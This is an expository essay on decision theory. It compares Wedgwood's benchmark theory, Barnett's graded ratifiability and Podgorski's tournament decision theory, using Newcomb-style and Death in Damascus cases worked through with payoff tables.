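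Causal decision theory already works this way. Suppose someone will give you 500 in one state, whatever you do. Every act's causal score rises by 500 times your present credence in that state, so the ranking stays the same. An act's evidential score rises by 500 times your credence in the state given that act, so the gift can change the evidential ranking even though your choice has no influence on whether you get it. Wedgwood thinks this is the mistake behind taking one box.

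Wedgwood defends using conditional credences by comparing choice with belief. The sentence "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may be true, and your evidence may support it, but it would be false if you believed it. He concludes that a belief should be guided by its probability on the assumption that you hold it, and that something similar is true of choices. A causal theorist can resist the comparison, since believing the sentence makes it false, whereas going to Damascus doesn't bring Death there. Egan's button case supports Wedgwood better, because the causal calculation gives too little weight to what pressing the button would reveal about Paul.

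### The formula

Let b(Sᵢ) be the benchmark for a state, the level of utility against which you measure the acts. Wedgwood's score for an act is:

ECV(X) = Σ Pr(Sᵢ | X) × [U(Sᵢ & X) − b(Sᵢ)]

Wedgwood holds that you should choose an act with the highest evidentially expected comparative value (ECV). When there are two acts, he sets the benchmark in each state halfway between their utilities in that state.

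In Newcomb's problem, with payoffs in thousands of dollars, the benchmark is 1000.5 if the opaque box is full and 0.5 if it is empty. In both states, taking one box yields 0.5 less than the benchmark and taking both yields 0.5 more, so the scores are −0.5 and 0.5 however reliable the predictor is. The million makes no difference because it raises the benchmark and the outcomes by the same amount.

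In the version of Death in Damascus where Aleppo is the better place to die, the benchmark is 550 in both states:

| | He waits in Aleppo | He waits in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 100 − 550 = −450 | 1100 − 550 = 550 |
| Go | 1000 − 550 = 450 | 0 − 550 = −550 |

Death will almost certainly be waiting in whichever city you choose, so staying scores −450 and going scores −550, and the theory recommends staying. Each score is minus half the regret from that choice, so with two acts the theory ranks them as Barnett's graded ratifiability does. In Egan's button case, if Paul's choice would settle whether he is a psychopath, pressing scores −45 and refraining scores −5.

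With more acts, the obvious benchmark is the average utility of all of them. An act's score is then its expected utility minus the average expected utility of all the acts, both conditional on your choosing that act. When the merchant offers his coin toss for 1, staying and going each score about −500 and buying the toss scores −0.67, so you should buy it. The calculation doesn't use your credences about which act you will choose. If your choice gives you no evidence about the state, the expected benchmark is the same for every act, so the acts rank as they do in causal decision theory.

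### Best, worst or average

Wedgwood also considers setting the benchmark at the best or the worst outcome available in each state. According to *Tournament Decision Theory*, two acts rank the same way wherever you set it. That is true in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes always wins by 1, but Wedgwood shows that it isn't true in general. Death in Damascus is a counterexample:

| Benchmark | Stay in Aleppo | Go to Damascus |
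|---|---|---|
| Best outcome in the state | −900 | −1100 |
| Average | −450 | −550 |
| Worst outcome in the state | 0 | 0 |

Using the worst outcome as the benchmark produces a tie because each act, if you choose it, is almost certainly the worse of the two. Using the best outcome also produces a tie when each act is the better one if you choose it. Podgorski describes a choice between two boxes, A and B. If the predictor predicted you would choose A, she put $10,000 in box A. If she predicted you would choose B, she put $1,000 in box B and also paid $1 million into your bank account. Measured against the best outcome, both choices score 0. Measured against the average, A scores 5 and B scores 0.5, in thousands of dollars. With two acts, each act's score against the average is halfway between its scores against the worst and best outcomes, so it takes account of both gains and losses.

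### Is the two-act rule right?

The bank account case also gives a reason to doubt benchmark theory. Your expected total is $1,001,000 given that you choose B, and only $10,000 given that you choose A. Evidential decision theory recommends B, but benchmark theory recommends A. Podgorski is comfortable with A, since choosing B to get the million looks like managing the news, but he notes that Bassett, discussing a similar case in 2015, found both choices rational.

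Wedgwood gives a similar example. If the predictor foresaw that you would take the left box, she put $100 in it and $120 in the right. If she foresaw that you would take the right box, she put $500 in it and $1,000 in the left. Taking the left box scores −10 and taking the right scores −250, so Wedgwood favours the left. He reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagreed.

People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem already accept that the right choice can leave them poorer than people who choose differently, so they may accept these verdicts too. Schwarz offers them a harder case in a blog post, *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*. He raises the value of pressing the button as a non-psychopath from 10 to 100. Pressing now scores −45 and refraining scores −50, so Paul should press according to the theory, although pressing is still virtually certain to kill him. Schwarz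 doesn't think pressing is clearly wrong in the original case, but he argues that anyone who thinks it is should think the same here. If so, the intuition against pressing may come from how badly it would turn out for Paul, which Gandalf's principle excludes from consideration, and not from how pressing compares with refraining in the same state.

### Two cases in Babylon

Adding a third act can cause trouble for the benchmark even when the two-act verdict seems right. In Podgorski's Sister from Babylon, you are the traveller who would rather die in Aleppo, but you can also go to Babylon, where Death's sadistic brother tortures and kills visitors. If Death predicts that you will go to Babylon, he leaves you to his brother and spends the day in Aleppo. Their sister is travelling from Babylon to Aleppo. If Death predicts Aleppo and you head for Babylon, she will catch you on the road and bring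 you back to him.

| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 100 | 1100 | 100 |
| Ride to Damascus | 1000 | 0 | 1000 |
| Head for Babylon | 100 | −500 | −500 |
| *Average* | *400* | *200* | *200* |

Staying in Aleppo falls short of its benchmark by 300, going to Damascus by 200, and going to Babylon by 700. The theory therefore recommends Damascus, though it recommended Aleppo when Aleppo and Damascus were the only options. Going to Damascus causally dominates going to Babylon, so adding Babylon should make no difference. But adding it lowers the benchmark by 350 in the state where Death predicted Damascus and by only 150 in the state where he predicted Aleppo, so dying in Damascus now falls less far short of the benchmark than it did before.

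The result is worse in Reunion in Babylon. Death's relatives are gathering in Babylon and will kill you if you go there. If Death predicted Babylon, one of them will find you wherever you are and hand you over to him.

| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Babylon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 100 | 1100 | −1 |
| Ride to Damascus | 1000 | 0 | −1 |
| Head for Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |
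| *Average* | *366* | *366* | *−1* |

Staying scores about −266, going to Damascus about −366, and going to Babylon 0. On this theory, you should go to Babylon, even though doing so is never better than either alternative and is worse unless Death predicted it. Philosophers call such an act *weakly dominated*. Babylon scores highest because your choice makes no difference if Death predicted Babylon, so going there meets the benchmark exactly.

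Setting the benchmark at the best or worst outcome fixes one case but not the other. The scores below are for Aleppo, Damascus and Babylon, in that order:

| Benchmark | Sister from Babylon | Reunion in Babylon |
|---|---|---|
| Best | −900, −1100, −1500: stay in Aleppo | −900, −1100, 0: go to Babylon |
| Average | −300, −200, −700: go to Damascus | −266, −366, 0: go to Babylon |
| Worst | 0, 500, 0: go to Damascus | 101, 1, 0: stay in Aleppo |

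The average benchmark can even favour an act that is worse than another in every state. In an example from Schwarz, you can press a red button, a green button or neither, and you are confident that your twin, who faces the same options, will do what you do. Your payoffs in dollars depend on your twin's choice:

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | 5 | 30 | 200 |
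| Press green | 55 | 0 | 40 |
| Press neither | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Red scores −35, green −30 and neither −40. The theory recommends green, which will almost certainly pay nothing, over a guaranteed $60.

### Leaving out the insane options

Wedgwood knew that poor options could distort the benchmark. You could always give all your money to a politician you despise, for example, or hurt someone with a kitchen knife. He shows that counting enough options like these would reverse his verdict about the left and right boxes.

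Adding one option can reverse benchmark theory's verdict in Newcomb's problem. Suppose you may also walk away with nothing, and the opaque box is full only if the predictor foresaw that you would take it alone. The options' average value is now 667 if the box is full and 1/3 if it is empty. Taking one box scores 333, taking both scores 2/3, and walking away scores −1/3. Adding more options that are each worth the same in every state brings the benchmarks closer together and moves the ranking towards that of evidential decision theory.

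Before he calculates the benchmark, Wedgwood therefore removes options that don't deserve to be taken seriously. These are any option that you are virtually certain you will never choose and any that another option dominates, even weakly. In Sister from Babylon and Reunion in Babylon, this leaves only Aleppo and Damascus, and the theory again recommends staying.

Removing options you are sure you won't choose makes the advice depend on a belief about what you will do, which the formula had avoided. Schwarz adds that removing them does little good, because we can describe someone who isn't certain that she will reject the bad option. If we assumed that people are always certain they won't choose irrationally, we would hardly need the rest of the theory.

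The dominance rule has attracted more criticism. Podgorski calls it ad hoc, because evidential decision theory would also recommend taking both boxes if it first removed dominated options. Schwarz points out that the rule, applied strictly, leaves only one option in Newcomb's problem, although Wedgwood's own calculation compares two. Podgorski also thinks the rule excludes insane options for the wrong reason. We can ignore them while deliberating because a reasonable procedure would never choose them, not because it might choose them if we let it.

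Wedgwood answers the charge by arguing that a dominated act loses to the act that dominates it in any two-act comparison, wherever the benchmark is set and whatever the probabilities, as long as none is zero. Evidential theorists can't make this argument, so the rule fits his theory better than it would fit theirs. But the argument relies on comparing acts two at a time, while his theory's final ranking measures every act against a shared benchmark.

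Excluding dominated options also does nothing about options that are only nearly dominated. Briggs, who also proves an impossibility theorem about rules of this kind, pointed out that small changes to such examples get around the exclusion. In Podgorski's version of Reunion in Babylon, the outcome of going to Babylon when Death predicted it rises from −1 to −0.99999999999. After this tiny improvement, Babylon is no longer dominated. It therefore stays in the calculation and wins easily, which means you must choose it.

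Wedgwood suggests a more elaborate procedure that might help. After the exclusions, you score the remaining options once for each possible subset of them, using that subset's average as the benchmark. You discard any option that never scores best, and repeat until every remaining option scores best at least once. Those options are all permissible. In the nearly dominated case, this procedure permits staying in Aleppo, going to Damascus or going to Babylon, so it no longer requires going to Babylon.

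Schwarz has another case in which no option comes close to being dominated. The setting is the same, with different payoffs:

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Press green | 0 | 10 | −40 |
| Press neither | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Pressing red and pressing green are both ratifiable, and each will almost certainly pay $10. Pressing neither will almost certainly pay nothing, and you would then wish you had pressed red. But if the benchmark is the average, red and green score 5 each and pressing neither scores 10, because the −40 lowers the average in the state where your twin presses neither. The elaborate procedure permits all three.

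### Independence, Bassett's critique and later work

Wedgwood rejects the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option does not change how the existing options compare. His two-act rule can favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, so any ranking of all three must reverse at least one of those verdicts. He sees no problem with this, because someone who can also choose C is in a different situation from someone who can choose only A or B. Schwarz agrees that independence can fail, but objects that in many cases the extra option clearly shouldn't matter.

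Bassett argued in 2015 that benchmark theory is committed to both accepting and rejecting independence. Wedgwood rejects independence as a general principle, yet he objects when an insane option changes the ranking of the others. He can reply that only options worth taking seriously may change the ranking. But then he needs a principled way to identify those options, and the nearly dominated cases cast doubt on the method he gives.

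Bassett also objected that Wedgwood gives too little reason for excluding weakly dominated acts, and that excluding them threatens to conflict with game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone, but a player's strategy may still be weakly dominated. Suppose two people each write A or B, and each wins 1 if both write A and nothing otherwise. Both writing B is an equilibrium, since neither would gain by switching alone. But Wedgwood's rule would exclude B, because writing A is never worse and is sometimes better. Excluding only acts that do worse than some alternative in every state would avoid this conflict, but then Babylon would rank highest in the original Reunion case.

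Wedgwood doesn't seem to have published a reply. No later title in his list of *Published Articles*, which runs to 2026, refers to benchmark theory. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* (2017), he argues that rational choices maximize expected goodness rather than a measure of the chooser's preferences, and sets aside the dispute between causal and evidential theories.

A related proposal, *Expected Comparative Utility Theory*, measures each act against the best alternative to it in each state. But it weights the states by their unconditional probabilities instead of their probabilities given the act. With two acts, it ranks them the same way as ordinary expected utility with those probabilities. If those probabilities are the agent's present credences, the traveller who is 60% sure of staying should still ride to Damascus.

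## Barnett's graded ratifiability and the difficulty of a third option

The traveller could have reached benchmark theory's verdict about two acts without a benchmark, by directly comparing what she would lose by each choice. David James Barnett, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, builds on that comparison in *Graded Ratifiability* (2022). Ordinary ratifiability is all or nothing, so it can't distinguish between two acts that both lack it. Barnett says in the abstract on PhilPeople's *David James Barnett* page that one of them may still seem preferable, so he makes ratifiability a matter of degree.

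### A rule for two acts

An act's degree of ratifiability is how much better or worse it looks than the alternative, supposing that you choose it. For an act X with one alternative Y, the degree is V_X(X) − V_X(Y). An act is ratifiable if its degree is zero or more. Barnett prefers the act with the higher degree, so if each act would look worse than the other once you had chosen it, he prefers the one that falls short by less.

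Other philosophers reached the same rule in different ways. In *Tournament Decision Theory*, Podgorski calls it "the promising thought". Gallow gets it from the idea that you should choose the act that gives you the best news about how much good your choice does. Pruss (2025) proposed an equivalent rule on his blog, then found that Barnett had already published it.

Subtracting Y's degree from X's gives the *pairwise margin*:

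M(X,Y) = V_X(X) − V_X(Y) + V_Y(X) − V_Y(Y)

If the margin is positive, X wins the comparison with Y. If it is zero, they tie. In Newcomb's problem with a practically infallible predictor, and payoffs in thousands of dollars, the margin of taking both boxes over taking one is

1 − 0 + 1001 − 1000 = 2.

With the 99% predictor it is 11 − 10 + 991 − 990, which is also 2. The million cancels because each subtraction compares two acts on the same evidence about the opaque box. A causally dominant act always wins because it looks better whichever of the two acts you suppose you have chosen.

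In the version of Death in Damascus where you would rather die in Aleppo, the margin of staying over going is

100 − 1000 + 1100 − 0 = 200.

So you should stay. Without the friends and family, the margin is 0 − 1000 + 1000 − 0 = 0, so the two cities tie. In Egan's button case, with the credences given earlier, refraining beats pressing by 85 − 8 = 77.

Pruss offers an argument for this kind of verdict that doesn't mention regret. Box A contains $10 if a predictor foresaw that you would choose A, and $60 if she foresaw B. Box B contains $50 if she foresaw A, and nothing if she foresaw B. Someone who picks A misses out on $40 and someone who picks B misses out on $60, so A comes out ahead by $20. If you took $10 out of box A in both states, the two boxes would be symmetric, and you should be indifferent between them. Putting the $10 back improves A whatever the predictor foresaw, so A should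 be the better choice.

Aleppo's advantage has the same source. The extra 100 for being there breaks a tie and is included in the margin twice, once for each act you might suppose you had chosen. But Pruss's argument covers only choices that you can build by improving one side of a symmetrical choice, and the button case isn't one of them.

With the figures Joyce uses, the rule also conflicts with Egan's intuition that you should refrain from shooting in Murder Lesion, the case of the gun and the wicked king. Podgorski cites this case as having an even starker imbalance than Damascus, but on these figures the imbalance favours shooting. Shooting falls short by 5 if you shoot, and refraining falls short by 7.5 if you refrain, so shooting wins by 2.5. Someone who shares Egan's intuition needs a different explanation for it. The rule shares benchmark theory's verdict that Paul should press Schwarz's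 altered button, by a margin of 10.

### Why act credences drop out

Causal decision theory uses the same four conditional values but weights them. If p is your act credence in X, and Y is the only alternative, then

CEU(X) − CEU(Y) = p × [V_X(X) − V_X(Y)] + (1 − p) × [V_Y(X) − V_Y(Y)]

The pairwise margin adds the two brackets without the weights, so it is twice the gap between the acts' causal scores when the agent thinks she is equally likely to choose either. If the traveller is 50% sure that she will stay in Aleppo, staying scores 600 and going to Damascus scores 500, so the margin is 200. If she becomes 60% sure, the causal ranking reverses, but the margin is still 200.

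A causal theorist might suspect that the rule just assumes a credence of one half. Podgorski answers that neither evaluation has a better claim to guide you, so there is no reason to use a forecast of your choice to decide between them. He considers this a general feature of *decision-dependence*, where something you need for evaluating your options depends on which option you take. Suppose you believe that you should do what is best for your own children, and you are deciding which of two children to adopt. You should then evaluate the options by how whichever child you adopt would fare. Evidence that you will probably adopt the first child doesn't seem to be a reason to adopt either one.

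### Choosing what you know is best

The rule sometimes disagrees with evidential decision theory even outside Newcomb's problem. One such case is the choice between two boxes with the possible $1 million in your bank account. With totals in thousands of dollars, it looks like this:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | 10 | 1000 |
| Take B | 0 | 1001 |

The margin of A over B is 10 − 0 + 1000 − 1001 = 9, so the rule requires A, while evidential theory recommends B. On the causal theory, if a is your credence that you will take A, A's score exceeds B's by 11a − 1, so the theory recommends A unless you are already at least 10/11 confident that you will take B.

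Both acts are ratifiable. Someone who takes B can be practically certain that the million is already in the bank, that box B contains $1,000 and that box A is empty. She knows that B is the best choice she could make, yet it is irrational under the rule. In *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?* (2023), Jack Spencer objects to graded ratifiability because he thinks it is always permissible to choose an option you know to be best, judged by what each option would actually bring about.

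Two-boxers have good reason to accept Spencer's principle. In Newcomb's problem, someone who takes both boxes knows she is choosing the best option, while someone who takes one box knows she is leaving $1,000 behind. The principle doesn't apply in Damascus, because anyone who settles on a city has excellent reason to think the other one would be better. A defender of the rule might reply that the person who takes B didn't know B was best until she chose it. But the rule itself evaluates acts by evidence you would have only if you chose them, so its defenders can't easily ignore that evidence here.

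Podgorski suggests a repair in a footnote and credits the idea to an anonymous reviewer. If both acts are ratifiable, both are permissible, and you compare the shortfalls only when neither act is ratifiable. If exactly one act is ratifiable, the original rule already selects it. He offers the repair to people who agree with Bassett that taking A and taking B are both rational, but it also answers Spencer's objection when there are only two acts.

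The repair permits more than it needs to in order to meet the objection. In Gallow's *Cake in Damascus*, your fairy godmother has left a cake in the city where she predicted you would go. She is right about 60% of the people who go to Aleppo and 90% of those who go to Damascus. Suppose the cake is worth 10. Given that you go to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 6 and Damascus 4, so Aleppo is better by 2. Given that you go to Damascus, Damascus is worth 9 and Aleppo 1, so Damascus is better by 8. The original rule therefore recommends Damascus by 8 − 2 = 6, which seems right, and evidential theory agrees. The repaired rule also permits going to Aleppo. Spencer's principle doesn't support that choice, because someone with a 60% chance of cake doesn't know that she has chosen the best city.

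A third act causes a more serious problem. In Three Shells, if you lift A, you get 1 and learn that the other shells are empty, while if you lift B or C, you nearly always get 9. The margin of B over A is 9 − 0 + 0 − 1 = 8. C beats A by the same amount, and B and C tie. So if you apply the original rule to each pair, A loses to both alternatives, even though anyone who lifts A knows that it is the best shell to lift.

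Whether Podgorski's repair helps depends on which alternatives count when you ask if an act is ratifiable. If all three shells count, only A is ratifiable, so the exemption for two ratifiable acts never applies. A still loses by 8 to each of the others, and Spencer's objection returns. If only the two shells being compared count, A and B are both ratifiable, and so are A and C. Every comparison is then a tie, and you may lift any shell, including A. This answers Spencer's objection but gives up the verdict that lifting A is wrong, which is what made Three Shells a problem for Jeffrey's rule. No theory can both keep that verdict and answer Spencer, because if it is wrong to lift A, it is sometimes wrong to choose what you know is best.

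### Adding up the perspectives

With two acts there are four conditional values, and the margin uses all of them. A third act brings the number to nine, and each act now has two alternatives to fall short of. The obvious way to extend the rule is to calculate an overall score for each act from the nine values and choose the act with the highest score. Wedgwood's theory does this with a benchmark. Podgorski also considers a simpler method, which he has never seen anyone defend, of adding up an act's conditional values:

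O(X) = Σ V_Y(X), summing over all the acts Y, including X

With two acts, X has the higher sum exactly when M(X,Y) is positive, so this *sum rule* agrees with Barnett's. Podgorski tests it with three acts in Brother in Babylon, a version of Sister from Babylon in which there is no sister and Death's brother always kills you if you go to Babylon.

| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Babylon | Sum |
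|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 100 | 1100 | 100 | 1300 |
| Go to Damascus | 1000 | 0 | 1000 | 2000 |
| Go to Babylon | −500 | −500 | −500 | −1500 |

Before Babylon became available, staying won by 1200 to 1000. Now the sum rule favors Damascus by 2000 to 1300. The whole change comes from the third column. If you went to Babylon, Death would be in Aleppo, and Damascus would then have been better than Aleppo. But that has little to do with what you should do if you don't intend to go to Babylon.

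Podgorski thinks this violation of independence is unusually bad for two reasons. First, in every state, Babylon is worse than at least one alternative and better than neither, so it ought to be irrelevant if any option is. Second, adding Babylon makes a forbidden act compulsory and a compulsory act forbidden. Many people would accept the much smaller change of a new option making a compulsory act merely permissible.

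The sum rule can go wrong even without a terrible third option. Suppose Babylon is closed, but you can stay in Aleppo either at home or at your cousin's house. If Death is in Aleppo, he will find you at either. The table then has two columns in which Death waits in Aleppo, one for each house. Staying in either house scores 100 + 100 + 1100 = 1300, and going to Damascus scores 1000 + 1000 + 0 = 2000. These are the same totals as in Brother in Babylon, but here they result only from describing one option as two.

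This is because adding up an act's conditional values ranks the acts exactly as causal decision theory would for someone who thought each of them equally likely. In Brother in Babylon, that means having a credence of one third that you will go and be tortured. Equal weights looked like a way to ignore forecasts when there were two acts, but the three-act case shows that the weights depend on how many acts there are and how finely you divide them. Gallow mentions a similar fault in orthodox causal theory, whose verdicts can change when you add options that differ from existing ones in no way you care about.

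### The Self-Esteem Theorem

The sum rule scores an act by the values in its row of the table. Benchmark theory, at least with the average as its benchmark, uses the values in the column for the act's selection. Under both, Babylon affects the comparison between Aleppo and Damascus. Podgorski proves that no formula can avoid this without giving up the two-act rule.

He calls V_X(X) an act's *self-esteem*, since it is the value the act has on the supposition that you choose it. The theorem concerns theories that meet these conditions:

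- Each act gets a single score, and one act ranks above another exactly when it has the higher score.
- The scores depend only on the conditional values. It makes no difference what you call the acts or how likely you think you are to choose them.
- How X ranks against Y depends only on V_X(X), V_Y(Y), V_X(Y) and V_Y(X).
- The theory covers every possible table of conditional values.

Podgorski states the third condition as his version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the others come from how he sets up the problem. The third condition is weaker than it may look, because it allows a third act to change the scores of X and Y, and even the gap between them, as long as it doesn't change which is higher.

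The Self-Esteem Theorem says that under these conditions, how X ranks against Y depends only on V_X(X) and V_Y(Y). To prove it, take a decision with the following conditional values, where each letter can be any number:

| | Given A | Given B | Given C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | p | q | p |
| Value of B | r | s | t |
| Value of C | p | u | p |

1. Compare A with C. All four of the relevant values are p, so the comparison looks the same if you swap the two acts. If A ranked above C, then C would also have to rank above A, which is impossible. So A and C have the same score.
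2. Since A and C have the same score, they must rank the same way against B.
3. The ranking of A against B depends on the self-esteems p and s, together with r and q. The ranking of C against B depends on p and s, together with t and u. By step 2, these rankings are the same.
4. But r, q, t and u can be any numbers. So changing the value of either act given the other never affects the ranking, and only the self-esteems p and s can matter.

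An example shows how the margin rule comes into conflict with this. Let A be staying in Aleppo and B be going to Damascus, with the usual values, so that p is 100, q is 1100, r is 1000 and s is 0. Let C be just like staying, except that it would be worth 0 instead of 1100 if Death were in Damascus. Then t is 1000 and u is 0. The margins are:

| Comparison | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100 − 1000 + 1100 − 0 = 200 | A wins |
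| B against C | 0 − 0 + 1000 − 100 = 900 | B wins |
| A against C | 100 − 100 + 100 − 100 = 0 | Tie |

Scores that matched these results would have to put A above B and B above C while giving A and C the same number.

An act's self-esteem is its evidential expected utility, so evidential decision theory passes Podgorski's test. So does a theory that ranks all acts equally, or one that prefers the act with the lower self-esteem, but ordinary decisions rule these out. When your choice is no evidence about the state, X's self-esteem, V_X(X), is just its expected utility, and any sensible theory prefers the act with more expected utility. If only the two self-esteems can matter, the theory must then prefer the act with the higher one in every other decision too, including Newcomb's problem, where taking one box has a self-esteem of 1000 and taking both has a self-esteem of 1.

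Simple causal decision theory avoids the problem by violating the second condition, because it calculates scores from act credences as well as conditional values. Anyone who wants to keep act credences out of the calculation and still take both boxes must give up either the single score or independence. Podgorski doesn't consider independence sacrosanct, and notes that moral philosophers such as Frances Kamm have discussed apparent exceptions to it. Independence also allows the ranking to change if adding C changes what your choosing A would tell you about the world, because the four values then change too.

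It isn't always clear whether a theory violates independence when a new option is added. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow describes a decision in which causal decision theory appears to violate it, so that people who follow the theory can be exploited and end up poor. He argues that this appearance rests on a mistake about when a choice among a few options is part of a choice among more. A defence like this might excuse some violations, but it would be hard to apply to Brother in Babylon, where adding the option of going to Babylon leaves the four values for Aleppo and Damascus unchanged.

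### Acts as voters

Briggs had proved a related result in 2010 by treating a decision as an election. The candidates are the acts, and for each act there is a voter, the person you would be if you had chosen it, with the evidence you would then have. A decision theory is a way of combining the votes. In the Damascus case, the voter who has chosen Aleppo votes for Damascus, and vice versa.

In Podgorski's translation, Briggs shows that no overall score can satisfy two principles at once. Under the first, a Pareto principle, A must score higher than B if no voter ranks B above A and at least one ranks A above B. Under the second, which Podgorski describes as a kind of self-sovereignty, the ranking of A against B can depend only on how the person who would have chosen A and the person who would have chosen B evaluate all the candidates.

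Suppose the voters for A and B are both indifferent between A and B, but the voter for C prefers A. The Pareto principle then requires A to rank above B. If the voter for C had preferred B, B would have to rank above A. This conflicts with the second principle, which doesn't allow the voter for C to change how A and B rank.

Someone might blame the Pareto principle for letting one voter outweigh two who don't care. Weakening it doesn't help. Suppose it applied only when every voter prefers A to B, and consider these conditional values:

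| | Given A | Given B | Given C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Value of B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Value of C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The voters for A and B both prefer A to B. Only the voter for C disagrees, and by the second principle you could change that voter's mind without affecting how A ranks against B. The preference for A would then be unanimous, so A must rank above B. The same argument puts B above C and C above A, and no set of scores can produce that cycle. The same pattern underlies Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

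Some paradoxes about voting disappear if voters can say how strongly they prefer one candidate to another. The same fix doesn't help here, because both principles place no limits on how a theory uses the sizes of the values.

Briggs's second principle, self-sovereignty, is slightly weaker than the independence condition in Podgorski's theorem. It lets the value of C affect the comparison between A and B, as long as A's or B's voter evaluates C. Benchmark theory with an average benchmark satisfies self-sovereignty but violates Pareto, for example when it recommends Babylon in Reunion in Babylon. The sum rule satisfies Pareto but violates self-sovereignty, because the person who went to Babylon casts the deciding vote in Brother in Babylon. Evidential theory satisfies self-sovereignty but violates Pareto in Newcomb's problem, where both voters prefer taking both boxes.

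Briggs concludes that no decision rule can do everything we want, but doesn't think this is always a practical problem. Where Eells's tickle defence works, the voters all have the same evidence about the state, so they have nothing to disagree about.

### Accepting the cycle

Barnett compares acts in pairs rather than giving each a single score. According to Gallow, Barnett holds that you should prefer A to B exactly when you would prefer A to B if they were your only options. Adding a third act therefore can't change your preference between the first two unless it changes their conditional values. In Brother in Babylon, you prefer Aleppo to Damascus by 200 and to Babylon by 1200, so Aleppo ranks first.

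The last table shows the drawback. A beats B by 1 − 0 + 2 − 1 = 2, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 2. Barnett accepts that your preferences then form a cycle. Gallow constructs another such cycle from three boxes of money. He thinks these preferences are irrational, because strict preference should be transitive and nobody should prefer an option to itself. He also suspects that nobody can have them. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C is firmly disposed to trade C for B and B for A. If she knows this, she is in effect disposed to trade C for A, so she can't also be firmly disposed to trade A for C. If she could, someone might lead her through the cycle repeatedly and charge her a fee for each trade, which is the worry behind money pumps.

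Jordan Howard Sobel's *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism* makes one kind of preference cycle easier to accept. Sobel separates "pairwise preferences", which are hypothetical choices between two options, from ordinary preferences, which compare how much you actually value things. He argues that a rational person's pairwise preferences can go in a circle but their ordinary preferences can't. Choosing A when only A and B are available doesn't commit you to anything when the options are B and C, because these are different situations and your choice may be evidence of different things in each.

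If the pairwise margins describe only hypothetical choices, Gallow's objection doesn't apply to them, but they don't yet establish what you prefer when all three acts are available. Barnett treats the results as preferences you have in that situation too, which exposes him to the objection. Podgorski adds that Barnett doesn't try to turn his account into a theory of what you ought to do, because of the difficulties that arise with three or more options. Someone facing the cycle therefore learns that she should prefer another act to whichever one she is considering, but she still has to choose one of the three.

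## Tournament decision theory

Podgorski answers her by keeping the pairwise comparisons and adding a second step that turns their results into permissions. He reaches this answer by asking why causal decision theory gets into trouble. In *Tournament Decision Theory*, he traces the trouble to decision-dependence, which means that the standard by which you judge your options changes with the option you choose.

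### A standard that shifts with the choice

Podgorski's adoption example shows the shift without any predictor, because you judge your choice by how it goes for whichever child becomes yours. He gives no figures, but it is easy to supply some that reproduce Death in Damascus. Call the children Ann and Ben, and say that another family will take whichever child you leave, and that each child would do better there:

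| | How Ann fares | How Ben fares |
|---|---|---|
| You adopt Ann | 6 | 6 |
| You adopt Ben | 9 | 5 |

If you adopt Ann, she does worse by 3 than if you had adopted Ben. If you adopt Ben, he does worse by 1 than if you had adopted Ann. Neither choice is ratifiable, and the pairwise margin favours Ben by 5 − 6 + 9 − 6 = 2. Someone who compared only the welfare of the child she would end up with, 6 for Ann and 5 for Ben, would adopt Ann. Evidential theorists make the same kind of comparison in other cases. Ann would do better than Ben in either family, so adopting her isn't the cause of her being happier than Ben.

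Podgorski calls this kind of dependence metaphysical, because your choice makes one child yours. In Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus the dependence is epistemic, because your choice changes only your evidence about the boxes or Death's whereabouts. Some views involve neither kind of dependence. For example, a utilitarian who ranks acts by the total happiness they would produce gets the same ranking whichever act she performs. But a view is decision-dependent if it ranks outcomes by how they treat the people who will exist or by the desires you will have over your life, because your choice can affect who will exist and what you will want.

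Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, use "decision dependence" more narrowly. A theory implies it if what you ought to do, given your beliefs, sometimes depends on what you believe you will do. Not all defenders of causal decision theory regard this as a defect. Fusco (2023) uses the consequences of decision dependence to answer a formal argument against the theory, and cites both Skyrms and Gibbard and Harper for the idea.

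Podgorski wants one solution for all these cases because he expects common problems to have common solutions. A repair that also works for the adopting parent is better supported than one designed only for predictors and boxes. He also means the wider diagnosis to interest people who distrust intuitions about such strange cases, and people willing to accept the drawbacks of causal or evidential theory. They may still hold some decision-dependent view about children or future desires, and that view will face its own Damascus case.

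This is a reason to look for a general method, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Someone might think that the parent should adopt Ben and still think that a traveller's evidence about Death should be treated differently. Podgorski allows that the best version of his theory may vary between domains.

### Matches and winners

Podgorski introduces the theory through an invented history of Calvinball, a sport in which every team has a different home field. There is no reason to prefer one team's field over another's, so each match consists of two games, one on each team's field, and the league adds up the scores. When Aleppo plays Damascus in the version where Aleppo is the better place to die, Aleppo loses 100–1000 at home and wins 1100–0 away, so it wins the match 1200–1000.

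The "home field" of an act is the evidence you would have if you chose it. Podgorski's theory is a template with two parts:

- **A match rule** decides, for any two options, whether one defeats the other or they tie. Podgorski uses the sign of the pairwise margin, so X defeats Y when M(X,Y) is positive, and they tie when it is zero.
- **A tournament solution** picks the winners from the defeat graph, the record of who defeated or tied with whom. The winners are the permissible options, and all the others are impermissible.

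The graph leaves out the size of each win, so a victory by 1 counts as much as a victory by 1000. Podgorski expects any reasonable tournament solution to respect the *Condorcet principle*, which says that if one option defeats every other option, it is the only winner.

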